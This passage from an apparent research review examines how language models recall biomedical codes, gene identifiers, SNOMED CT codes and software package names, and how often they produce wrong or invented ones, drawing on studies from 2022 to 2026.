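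The two models' lists have almost no overlap. "Intellectual disability, severe" (HP:0010864) is on both, so the article slightly overstates the difference when it calls them completely divergent. The full sets of wrong codes also overlap little between the models. With the abstracts, 63% of GPT-4's wrong codes under the first prompt came up again under the similarly worded second prompt, but only 4% of them came up when GPT-3.5 got the first prompt.

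Some of the errors concern diseases that have no HPO code, so the models had no correct code to recall. For "Angelman's syndrome", GPT-3.5 gave the code for decreased body weight and GPT-4 gave the code for poor wound healing. GPT-3.5 also gave the code for profound intellectual disability for Prader-Willi syndrome, neurofibromatosis type 2 and bilateral acoustic neuromas. The last two involve tumours of the nerves and have no close connection with intellectual disability, so the repeated code looks like a fallback. For neurofibromatosis type 2, GPT-4 gave the code for cerebral hamartoma, which is at least a growth in the nervous system, so this error looks more like confusion with a related term.

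These examples agree with the results on the Gene Ontology, where GPT-3.5 favoured popular codes and GPT-4 didn't. But there are only a handful of them, and an error can also appear on the list because the same disease name occurs in many of the abstracts.

A few errors came back under almost every prompt, but most did not recur consistently even when the same prompt was repeated. When the researchers ran GPT-4 five times with the same prompt, 76% of the correct codes appeared in all five runs, compared with 28% of the wrong ones. Although the temperature was 0, this was less consistent than the near-perfect agreement Bombieri and colleagues found when they repeated a prompt. The task may explain the difference, since a small change early in a long list can alter everything after it.

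One prompt allowed the models to leave the code blank if they couldn't find one. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 produced 460 codes from the abstracts, down from 978 under the most similar prompt without the option, and 53 from the examination notes, down from 167. On the notes, the share of its codes that were correct rose from 51% to 68%, but it found less than half as many of the expected codes as before. GPT-4's output barely changed. The prompt also asked for "phenotypes" instead of "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities", so the blank option may not explain the whole change. Even so, the number of wrong codes from GPT-3.5 seems to depend a good deal on whether the prompt lets it leave the code blank.

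Invented codes were very rare in this study, with at most 14 for any prompt. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, by contrast, GPT-4o invented 34% of the 117 HPO terms it produced from photographs of patients. The rates may differ partly because written descriptions, unlike photographs, often contain the name of the symptom.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the popularity analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4's results suggest that stronger models would show little bias on well-known vocabularies, and the pattern across the eight combinations suggests that obscure ones are a better place to look for it. A new test would also have to separate real codes from nonexistent ones, because *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that 18% to 54% of the codes GPT-5.2 and two recent Claude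 models gave for a large clinical vocabulary were invalid when the models had no lookup tool.

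## Biomedical identifiers: which ones models recall, and what fine-tuning adds

A model would fall back on a common code only when it can't recall the right one. Daniel Hier of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Tayo Obafemi-Ajayi of Missouri State University and their co-authors have published several linked studies of which codes models recall and whether extra training can teach them more. They scored each answer as right or wrong and did not report how common the wrong codes were, so the studies can show where frequency fallback could occur, but not whether it does.

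### Exposure to the code

Do and colleagues asked GPT-4 for HPO codes and for the gene symbols that match protein names. It got 8% of the codes and 95% of the gene symbols right. They then tested two possible predictors of its accuracy, the frequency of the term in biomedical papers and the frequency of its identifier. Only the identifier's frequency predicted whether GPT-4 would be right.

Doctors often write "seizure" but rarely add its HPO code, HP:0001250, so a term can be far more common than its code. Hier and colleagues found that an HPO term occurs 30,903 times on average in PubMed Central, but its code only 1.1 times. For comparison, they used 4,023 terms from the cellular-component part of the Gene Ontology, which names places in the cell such as the nucleus. Those terms occur 3,962 times on average and their codes 9.9 times. GPT-4o gave the right code for 17.8% of the cellular-component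 terms and 8.8% of the HPO terms, and Llama 3.1 405B did about as well (16.7% and 9.3%). Both models did better on the vocabulary with rarer terms but more common codes.

Many terms have no recorded use. Of the cellular-component terms, 54.4% appear in no protein annotation, an even higher share than in the HPO. The success rate on unused terms was 0.3% for the HPO and 0.4% for the cellular components. Specific recall contributes almost nothing for these terms, so they would be the best place to look for frequency fallback.

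Scores for the same model depend heavily on which terms are in the test. In *When Less Is Not More*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) tested GPT-4o only on the 11,225 HPO terms used to annotate at least one disease, and it got 13.1% right. When they sorted these terms into eight groups by frequency, accuracy was highest in the most frequent group and fell below 20% after the second.

The choice of terms also helps explain conflicting accuracy figures for the Gene Ontology. Do and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy as 67% in a table but about 35% in a figure caption. The 67% is almost certainly the error rate, because 599 correct answers out of 1,839 terms is 33%. Pericharla and colleagues later got a similar result, 35.6%, with GPT-4o on cellular-component terms. Hier and colleagues report a lower figure, 17.8%, but only about 1,830 of their 4,023 terms have any recorded use. The 1,839 terms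 in Do and colleagues' paper are probably roughly the same ones, and leaving out the unused terms would about double Hier and colleagues' score.

### Codes that begin with 000

Hier and colleagues tested which of nine features of terms and codes predicted success. Most of the strong predictors measured exposure, but one was whether the code began with 000. Both models were more likely to recall HPO codes that did, even after a regression controlled for the other features. The effect was negligible in the Gene Ontology.

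Hier and colleagues suggest that some HPO codes may be easier to produce because of how tokenizers split them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gene Ontology codes also have seven digits and the same tokenizers presumably split them the same way. Part of the apparent tokenization effect may be due to popularity. If the codes beginning with 000 belong to older and more common terms, a regression would need to model popularity very well to separate the two effects. Hier and colleagues standardized their counts but don't mention taking logarithms, and a few very large counts can make a regression underestimate the effect of popularity among ordinary terms.

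Lucky guesses can't directly account for the effect. About 6,460 of the 10,000 seven-digit numbers that begin with 000 are real HPO codes. A model that writes 000 and then four random digits will produce a real code about 65% of the time, but it will almost never produce the right one.

A tendency to start with 000 could still help a model recall a code it has memorized only weakly. For a code such as HP:0001251 (ataxia), the tendency supplies the first chunk, and the model needs to remember only the rest. For HP:0200041 (skin erosion), the model must remember the code well enough to override that tendency at the first chunk. Greedy decoding should produce this preference for frequent beginnings even if no single code is especially frequent.

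A real but wrong code is also weaker evidence of memorization in the HPO than in the Gene Ontology, where such a code was probably memorized. HPO codes are so dense that a model that has learned only the usual beginning and guesses the rest would produce a real code two times out of three.

Hier, Platt and Nguyen (2025), in *Prior Knowledge Shapes Fine-Tuning Success for Biomedical Term Normalization*, asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the codes of 799 terms from neurologists' notes. The model's tokenizer splits each seven-digit code into chunks of three, three and one digits, and they counted how many chunks the model got right. It got none right for 330 terms, one for 364, two for 72 and all three for 33.

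Many of the one- or two-chunk matches that they interpret as partial knowledge of a code could come from the common beginning, 000. A model that started every answer with 000 and had no other information would match at least one chunk for about 40% of all HPO terms, including chance matches on the last digit. The actual figure was 59%. However, terms from doctors' notes are more common than the average HPO term, and a larger share of their codes may begin with 000.

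A partly correct code can also reflect the topic of the question, because related HPO terms often have nearby numbers. For example, seizure (HP:0001250), ataxia (HP:0001251), mild intellectual disability (HP:0001256), areflexia (HP:0001284) and tremor (HP:0001337) are all neurological. A model could learn that neurological signs tend to have codes in this range without memorizing any individual code. The range also includes very common codes, such as the one for seizure, so it is again hard to tell whether an answer reflects topic or frequency.

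### One gene, two identifiers

Genes allow a more direct comparison of arbitrary and lexicalized identifiers. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives each human gene a symbol and a number, such as TP53 and HGNC:11998. In the April 2026 version of their study, Pericharla and colleagues asked models for both. GPT-4o got 98.7% of the symbols right but only 8.5% of the numbers. Llama 3.1 8B got 79.5% of the symbols and none of the numbers.

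A model can often work out a gene's symbol from its name, but the name "tumor protein p53" gives no clue to the gene's HGNC number, 11998. Even memorizing every other gene's number would only let the model rule those numbers out.

However, a gene symbol in the sample appears 9,309 times on average in PubMed Central, while an HGNC number appears once. This difference in exposure could account for most of the gap in accuracy, even though both identifiers refer to the same genes.

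Pericharla and colleagues tested for a link in meaning between names and identifiers by comparing the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B computes for them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 2025 version, the similarity between a protein name and its own gene symbol averaged 0.54, compared with 0.48 for other symbols. There was no such difference for HPO and Gene Ontology codes. The 0.06 gap is small, and the 2026 version describes the link in meaning as a contributing but not dominant factor.

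### Training on some pairs and testing on others

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, specialized set of examples. It offers a better test of whether a model can infer identifiers, because researchers can withhold some pairs from training. Pericharla and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs from each vocabulary. They worded each pair in five ways and ran through the set 20 times, so each pair appeared 100 times in training. They used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. They then tested the models on the training pairs and on 600 withheld pairs of similar popularity.

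| Correct answers before and after fine-tuning | Trained pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 1.0% → 43.7% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
| Gene symbol to name | 45.8% → 96.0% | 48.9% → 69.9% |

The fine-tuned model learned 20.7% of the trained HPO pairs and 42.8% of the trained Gene Ontology pairs. Among the withheld pairs, it newly got 0.2% of the HPO pairs and 1.2% of the Gene Ontology pairs right, but it also newly got 1.3% of the Gene Ontology pairs wrong, so it made no net gain there. It beat GPT-4o on both HPO and Gene Ontology codes, but only on pairs whose answers had appeared a hundred times during fine-tuning.

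With gene symbols, some of the improvement carried over to withheld cases: the model got 8.2% newly right and 4.3% newly wrong. The gain was much larger in the other direction, from symbol to name, but it may not reflect new knowledge of the withheld genes. Only exact matches counted, so the model could have already known a gene and only needed to learn the official style of naming. Either way, what the model learned from the symbols helped it with new cases, unlike what it learned from the numbers.

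### Why the model learned some codes and not others

Every pair appeared equally often in training, so the number of exposures there can't explain why the model learned some pairs and not others. Popularity was a good predictor. The HPO codes the model learned averaged 2.5 mentions in PubMed Central, compared with 0.6 for those it didn't learn. For the Gene Ontology, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. One or two extra mentions among trillions of tokens are unlikely to matter in themselves, but they probably indicate that a code is also more common in databases and elsewhere on the web.

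Pericharla and colleagues think earlier exposure leaves a weak trace that fine-tuning can strengthen. In the mixture model, λ for these codes may already be close to the level at which the right code becomes the most likely answer. The journal version of the study by Hier, Platt and Nguyen, *Prior Knowledge Shapes Success When Large Language Models Are Fine-Tuned* (2025), offers some support. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the whole HPO for only three passes, and its correct answers on the 799 neurological terms rose from 32 to 118. Accuracy improved significantly for terms where the original model had got one or two chunks right, but not where it had got none.

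They also sampled 50 answers per term from the original model at temperature 1. For 721 of the 799 terms, none of the 50 was correct. This doesn't prove that the model had no memory of those codes, because a model with a 2% chance of giving the right code on each draw would still miss it in all 50 about 36% of the time.

Average popularity doesn't fully explain which identifiers the model learned. HPO codes and HGNC numbers are both arbitrary and average one mention in PubMed Central, yet the model learned 20.7% of the trained HPO pairs and only 1.2% of the HGNC pairs. A few frequent numbers may inflate the HGNC average, making the typical HGNC number rarer than the typical HPO code. HPO codes may also be easier to learn because they share a beginning, which the model doesn't need to relearn for each pair. These experiments don't separate the two explanations.

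The amount learned also varies a lot with the set-up. The 2025 version used 200 training pairs per vocabulary, and the model learned 77% of the Gene Ontology codes and 2.5% of the HPO codes. The later version used more pairs, covered all three parts of the Gene Ontology and excluded unused codes, so it's hard to say which change mattered. Accuracy on withheld codes barely improved in either version.

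With enough training, a small model can memorize nearly the whole HPO. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on the names and codes of all 17,066 terms. The model then gave the right code more than 99% of the time, but it struggled when they changed the wording of the sentence.

When synonyms that the model hadn't seen in training replaced the official names, accuracy fell to 11.2%. A second model, trained on half of the synonyms as well, got 92.7% of the unseen ones right. Pericharla and colleagues didn't find such transfer, but their task was different. Here, the code for "hearing impairment" was already in the training data, so the model could use meaning to recognize "hearing loss" as another name for it. Meaning doesn't help the model produce a code it hasn't seen.

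### What the wrong answers looked like

This research group's closest description of the wrong codes is a remark in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). They asked several models to match 1,820 clinical signs to HPO terms and codes. When a model made a mistake, it usually named the right term, or nearly the right one, but attached a real code that belonged to something else. This matches the first half of the definition of frequency fallback. The second half requires the wrong code to be a common one, but they did not report how often each wrong code appears in the literature. Some of these answers could also be guesses that happened to match real codes, since real codes densely fill the range beginning with 000.

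The models struggled mainly with the codes and much less with the medicine. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 85% when the prompt included 20 candidate terms with their codes.

Some of the data for a proper test may already exist. Hier, Platt and Nguyen sampled 39,950 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and have counts of how often each HPO code appears in PubMed Central. Comparing the counts for the model's wrong codes with those for other HPO codes would show whether it favours common ones. A fair comparison would also have to allow for topic and for the model's tendency to begin codes with 000.

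Wang and colleagues give one specific wrong answer, from September 2023, when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the HPO code of "vascular dilatation". It didn't recognize the term and suggested "arterial dilation", which doesn't exist in the HPO, with the code HP:0012824. That is the real code for "Severity", which is unrelated to blood vessels. Neither similarity in meaning nor the usual 000 beginning explains the choice. Frequency might, but Wang and colleagues don't say how common the code is, and one example isn't enough to tell.

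Their prompt was an unfinished sentence about the term and its code. It didn't instruct ChatGPT to return only the code, so the model could abstain. ChatGPT got about 20% of the codes right, mostly for common conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. With less common terms, it sometimes replied that it was unfamiliar with the term instead of guessing, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often. In other cases it wrongly replied that a term, such as "neoplasm", had no HPO code. A study that counts every reply without a code as abstention would therefore make the model look more cautious than it is.

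## Medical codes and software packages: invented identifiers

Because HPO codes are densely packed, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a wrong but real code or guessed it. This is easier for SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary that hospitals use to record diagnoses, findings and procedures, because its codes include a check digit to catch typing errors.

The SNOMED CT code for diabetes mellitus, for example, is 73211009. The final 9 is a check digit, calculated from the digits before it by a fixed rule. A simple rule would be to make all the digits add up to a multiple of ten, so 4271 would get a final 6. The actual rule is more elaborate and catches any error in one digit, as well as any swap of two neighbouring digits. Only 9 is a valid check digit for 7321100, so 73211004 can't be a code in any release of SNOMED CT.

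Lists of codes exported from a database won't contain codes with a wrong check digit, and hospital software can reject such codes. Apart from occasional typing errors, these codes should be absent from training text, so a model that produces one has very probably made it up. A model that ignores the check-digit rule when it makes up a code will still get the digit right about one time in ten.

### Codes that fail the check

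Logan Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (November 2026). Their data set has 272 summaries, with 68 in the test set. In one setting, the prompt listed phrases from a summary and the model had to give a code for each, with no option to abstain. In other settings, the model also had to find the phrases.

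When the models had no lookup tool, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the US release of SNOMED CT, depending on the model and the setting. If each distinct code is counted once, the range is 19% to 55%. At least 96% of these distinct nonexistent codes break SNOMED CT's formatting rules, nearly always because the check digit is wrong. The article's conclusion gives this share as about a third, but its tables contradict that.

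The two ways of counting give such different results because the models repeated invented codes less than real ones. When the models were given the phrases, the average real code appeared 3.4 to 4.6 times as often as the average nonexistent one. Some of the repetition of real codes is legitimate, since common diagnoses should get the same code in many summaries. A few invented codes recurred often, but many others appeared only once or a few times.

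A code that fails SNOMED CT's check may still be a real code from another vocabulary. Blood-test abbreviations such as MCV (the average size of the red blood cells) were among the terms for which the models gave the most codes that don't exist in SNOMED CT. For these abbreviations, GPT-5.2 often gave codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of them, 787-2, is a correct LOINC code for MCV, while another, 33728-7, stands for the maximum size of a tumour. GPT-5.2 had presumably memorized these LOINC codes, and some of the "invented" codes it repeated most may be among them. The Claude models more often made up codes that looked like SNOMED CT codes.

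Roughly another 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired. The models probably learned these from older text, which rarely indicates the release a code belongs to.

One of the prompts told the models to give nine zeros if they were unsure of a code. Under this prompt, 19% of GPT-5.2's distinct codes did not exist, compared with 38% when it had to code a given list of phrases. For both Claude models, the share of nonexistent codes was higher under the nine-zeros prompt. The comparison is a poor test of abstention, though, because that prompt also required the models to find the phrases themselves, and GPT-5.2 found fewer than one in ten.

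### Common concepts and common codes

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often the models invented codes for it. This doesn't rule out a role for frequency, because they didn't measure how often each code appears in text, which predicted GPT-4's accuracy in Do and colleagues' test.

The blood-test abbreviations MCV and WBC (white blood cell count) appear throughout hospital notes, yet they were among the phrases given the most nonexistent codes. Text that attaches a code to these tests may well use LOINC, which would leave a model little chance to learn the SNOMED CT code.

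The correlation also concerns the concept in the question, while frequency fallback is about the code in the answer. A model could give the same common code for both rare and familiar concepts, and the correlation would still be close to zero.

### Real codes for the wrong concept

Born and colleagues report what percentage of the models' codes were right and what percentage did not exist. The rest, calculated by subtraction, were real codes for the wrong concept. The table covers the setting with given phrases.

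| Share of all answers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right code | 29.8% | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| Nonexistent code | 14.3% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Real code, wrong concept | 55.9% | 41.1% | 41.9% |

Most of the errors were real codes (80% for GPT-5.2, 75% for Opus and 68% for Sonnet). About nine in ten of the older models' wrong Gene Ontology codes were also real.

The check digit gives a rough idea of how many of these real codes were lucky guesses. Of GPT-5.2's distinct codes, 36.9% broke the formatting rules. If one made-up code in ten passes the check by chance, one should pass for every nine that fail, or about 4.1% of the distinct codes. Even if all of these matched real codes, they would make up less than 7% of the distinct real codes GPT-5.2 gave. The same calculation gives about 6% for Opus and 12% for Sonnet. The models had probably memorized most of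 the real codes they produced, including the wrong ones.

Frequency fallback could account for some of these errors, but 56% is too high an upper limit for GPT-5.2, because some of its "wrong" codes were reasonable. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system that produced most of the answer key. This affects which codes count as right, but not whether a code exists. In one summary, the original key coded the abbreviation "Creat" as a creatinine measurement, but the revised key codes it as a creatinine measurement in serum, so a model that gave the original code would now count as wrong.

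The appendix on the position of wrong codes in the SNOMED CT hierarchy offers a little evidence on the rest. General codes are often the popular ones and sit near the top, so fallback should usually put wrong codes higher than the right ones. The median difference was zero for both Claude models, but this doesn't rule out fallback, because some popular codes are quite specific. GPT-5.2's wrong codes were typically one level higher, which could reflect either frequency or similarity, as in the seizure example.

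Many of the wrong codes seem to be close in meaning to the right ones. Born and colleagues rescored the answers, giving partial credit for codes whose names are similar in meaning to the right one. When the phrases were supplied, this raised GPT-5.2's score on their measure of overlap with the answer key from 6.7% to 38.8%. Unrelated medical terms can also earn some credit under this method, so the increase overstates how close the answers were.

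Repeating Bombieri and colleagues' popularity analysis on these wrong codes would be a proper test. It would have to account for the prompt, which included three real SNOMED CT codes to illustrate the answer format. If one of those codes kept appearing as a wrong answer, the model might have copied it from the prompt.

### What a list of candidates changes

Born and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a program looks up information and adds it to the prompt. For each phrase a model had picked out, the program found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 gave none, and each Claude model gave one.

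When the models found the phrases and recalled the codes themselves, 68% to 72% of their codes were right, compared with only 16% to 20% with retrieval. The search probably handled abbreviations poorly, since "MCV" doesn't look much like the official name of any concept. In the earlier test on HPO terms, though, a list of 20 candidates made GPT-4o more accurate. A list of real codes prevents invention, but if the right code isn't on it, the model can only choose a wrong one or decline to answer.

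### Package names that nobody has registered

A software package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The names are mostly made from ordinary words, so a model can construct a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. This is a security risk, because an attacker can register that name, publish malicious code under it, and wait for people to install it.

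In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Code doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers usually asked the model that wrote the code to name them. They then looked up each package name in a list of all registered packages.

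Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names on average, and open models invented 21.7%. There were 205,474 different invented names, so each appeared about twice on average.

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the invented names were random by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A name with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only 35% of the time, so many of the persistent names must have been more likely than that. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens slightly increased the share of invented names on average.

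In Bombieri and colleagues' temperature test, GPT-3.5's answers for rare terms with arbitrary codes varied, since nothing in a term's label favours one number over another. A programming task, however, makes some words more likely than others in a package name. Suppose the task makes the first half of a name 97% likely, and naming conventions then make the second half 97% likely. The whole name has a probability of 0.94 and will appear in all ten runs more than half the time, even if the model has never seen it before. A repeated answer shows that the model's probabilities are concentrated on one string, but not that the model memorized it.

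### How invented names resemble real ones

If models took these names from common training text, different models should often invent the same ones. But 81% of the invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. This figure understates the overlap, because a name that appears only once can't be shared but counts as much as one that appears a hundred times. Even so, the overlap seems low, given that several of the models came from the same families and had presumably learned from similar data.

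Spracklen and colleagues also measured the edit distance from each invented Python name to the closest real one, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace. It was 1 or 2 for 13.4% of the names, 3 to 5 for 37.9%, and at least 6 for 48.6%. They conclude that most of the names are not simple misspellings. But edit distance is a poor guide to where a name came from, because adding "plus" to a real name gives a distance of up to 4 even though the source is obvious, and a short name may be close to a real one by chance.

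Some of the invented names were real identifiers from another registry, much like GPT-5.2's LOINC codes. Of the 76,489 names in this analysis, 8.7% belonged to JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% belonged to Python packages that existed between 2020 and 2022 and were later deleted, so outdated memories account for very few of them.

### Unregistered names in the training text

A package name can be missing from PyPI and still be common in training text. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for such names in the import lines of code written by eight models, then searched large collections of web text for them. Of the 73 nonexistent package names in OLMo's code, 28 appeared in its published training data. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers had to search public collections that may resemble the models' training text, and they found 42% to 72% of the names.

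A reading of some of the matching documents revealed several explanations. A name could belong to a file in someone's own project, to a function inside another package, or to a package that PyPI lists under a different name. For example, programmers install the Django REST framework as "djangorestframework" but import it as "rest_framework", so a model that writes "rest_framework" in the import line has not made an error.

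Absence from a registry is weaker evidence of invention than a failed check digit. A match in the training text is also weak evidence of memorization. One package name that Ravichander and colleagues found there was "container", a word that would appear in any large collection of English text whether or not a model had learned it as a package name.

The examples also include "your_module" and "yourapp". Tutorials use names like these as placeholders for the reader to replace, so a model that outputs them is plausibly reproducing a familiar string. But they aren't good examples of frequency fallback, because they may be placeholders in its output too.

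The usual error rate doesn't show whether a model is falling back on frequent package names, because it counts only names that don't exist. A model that suggested NumPy, a very popular package for numerical work, for every task would have an error rate of zero. Spracklen and colleagues found that the models with the lowest rates suggested a smaller range of well-known packages. They recommend this as a cautious strategy, and it may well be one, but a model that fell back on popular packages would produce the same pattern.

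*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how rarely they invent package names and, separately, on whether the real packages they suggest suit the task. Of the methods tested on eight small open models, greedy decoding had the best average balance between the two scores. This is some evidence against a strong fallback to popular names under greedy decoding, since a model that kept suggesting popular but irrelevant packages would do badly on the second score.

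### Package names in newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. In April 2026, Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models gave did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek, whose weights are open, was no worse than the others.

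Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, partly because they counted correct import lines as errors. The latest version, from November 2026, checks every name against the live registries. Djire and colleagues found a similar problem with modules that come with a programming language and so don't appear in any registry. Counting these as invented had raised some Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

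Churilov's five models invented 2,282 names, 104 of which came from all five. These 104 made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names, averaging 26 mentions each, against 1.7 for the others. Some imbalance is inevitable, because a name needs at least five mentions to come from all five models. The gap is still large, and it changes what the 2024 results suggested. Most invented names may be peculiar to one model, but a few shared names account for much of the problem.

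Churilov suggests two explanations for the shared names. The models may all have memorized informal package names from tutorials and forum posts. Alternatively, they may have learned the same naming conventions and applied them too widely, so that each model constructs the same name independently. Just over half of the 104 names are a single edit away from a registered package's name, which is compatible with both explanations.

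*Names Can Hurt* (2026) has an example that fits the first explanation. It uses a classifier to flag suspicious package names suggested by coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the 179 flagged suggestions exist on PyPI. The most frequent of these was "pil", with 36 flags, but the package most users would want is Pillow. Code that uses Pillow imports it as PIL, so that name will have appeared often in a model's training data. A common string does seem to replace the right one here, but it is closely related to the package the user needs, so this isn't frequency fallback in the strict sense.

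Newer models also invent packages for the programming language Rust. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,794 tasks. The models invented packages at similar rates, which changed little with model size or sampling settings. The invented names followed four recurring patterns, which the researchers interpret as signs of systematic confusion. For example, a model can mistake part of Rust's standard library for a separate package because the two look alike in code.

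### Answers that come from the prompt

Repeated strings can also come from the prompt. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, the share of invented names in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the share reached 81% to 95%. Anyone who counted the wrong answers without looking at the prompts might conclude that the models were strongly biased toward those names.

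A study of hidden internet addresses shows how hard it can be to tell where a repeated answer comes from. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to find an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) concealed in a program. When a model gave an answer that wasn't in the program, it was nearly always 192.168.17.101, which accounts for 206 of the 225 false answers they list. Gemini 1.5 Pro must have produced almost all of these, because the other four models gave only about 15 false answers in total.

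Morales and colleagues think the models fall back on private addresses, which belong to home and office networks, because these are a plausible default. That may explain the first half of the address but not the rest. The default address of many home routers, 192.168.1.1, is surely far more common in online text, yet it appears only four times in the list. The prompt contained an example of the answer format, so the model may have copied the address from there. It may also have partly decoded the hidden address, as Morales and colleagues themselves suggest.

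## Rare facts: how recall falls with frequency and which wrong answers appear

The evidence that models do better on codes that appeared often in training is mostly correlational. For ordinary facts, researchers have also removed text from the training data and retrained the model. The drawback of using ordinary facts is that a model can often guess the answer from the question, which it can't do with an arbitrary code.

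### Counting documents and taking them away

For each of thousands of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents in 2.1 terabytes of text, they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database.

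The count of relevant documents is rough. In a check of one counted document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

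Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues directly tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer more accurately. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of 100 questions from each frequency range and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, and the difference between them was small.

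The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to control for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those too. A comparison with common facts whose documents remained would have separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of less training. They describe the general loss in performance as slight, so the missing documents probably explain most of the drop.

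The experiment shows that frequency affects recall, but it doesn't show which wrong answers replaced the correct ones. The researchers also found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the answer no longer predicted accuracy. If the model fell back on common answers, it should sometimes be right by luck when the true answer is common. The absence of that pattern is only weak evidence against a strong fallback, because trivia questions are so varied that few share an obvious default.

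Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using a simpler measure, views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Their PopQA test has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what colour something is. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and GPT-3, which is far larger, got 19%.

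They also noticed that models often gave the dominant answer, such as "red" for questions about colour, when a type of question had few possible answers. This is close to frequency fallback, and it can raise accuracy. Models did well on questions about countries however obscure the subject was, probably because they could guess the country from the subject's name.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

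Both of these studies are now dated. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Tests of newer models suggest that this estimate was too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They measured separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it continue the passage or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered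 each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first, and about 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. The next table compares facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
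|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

The gap has therefore narrowed, and most of what remains is a problem of recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise treats topic frequency and model size as the two main factors in recall.

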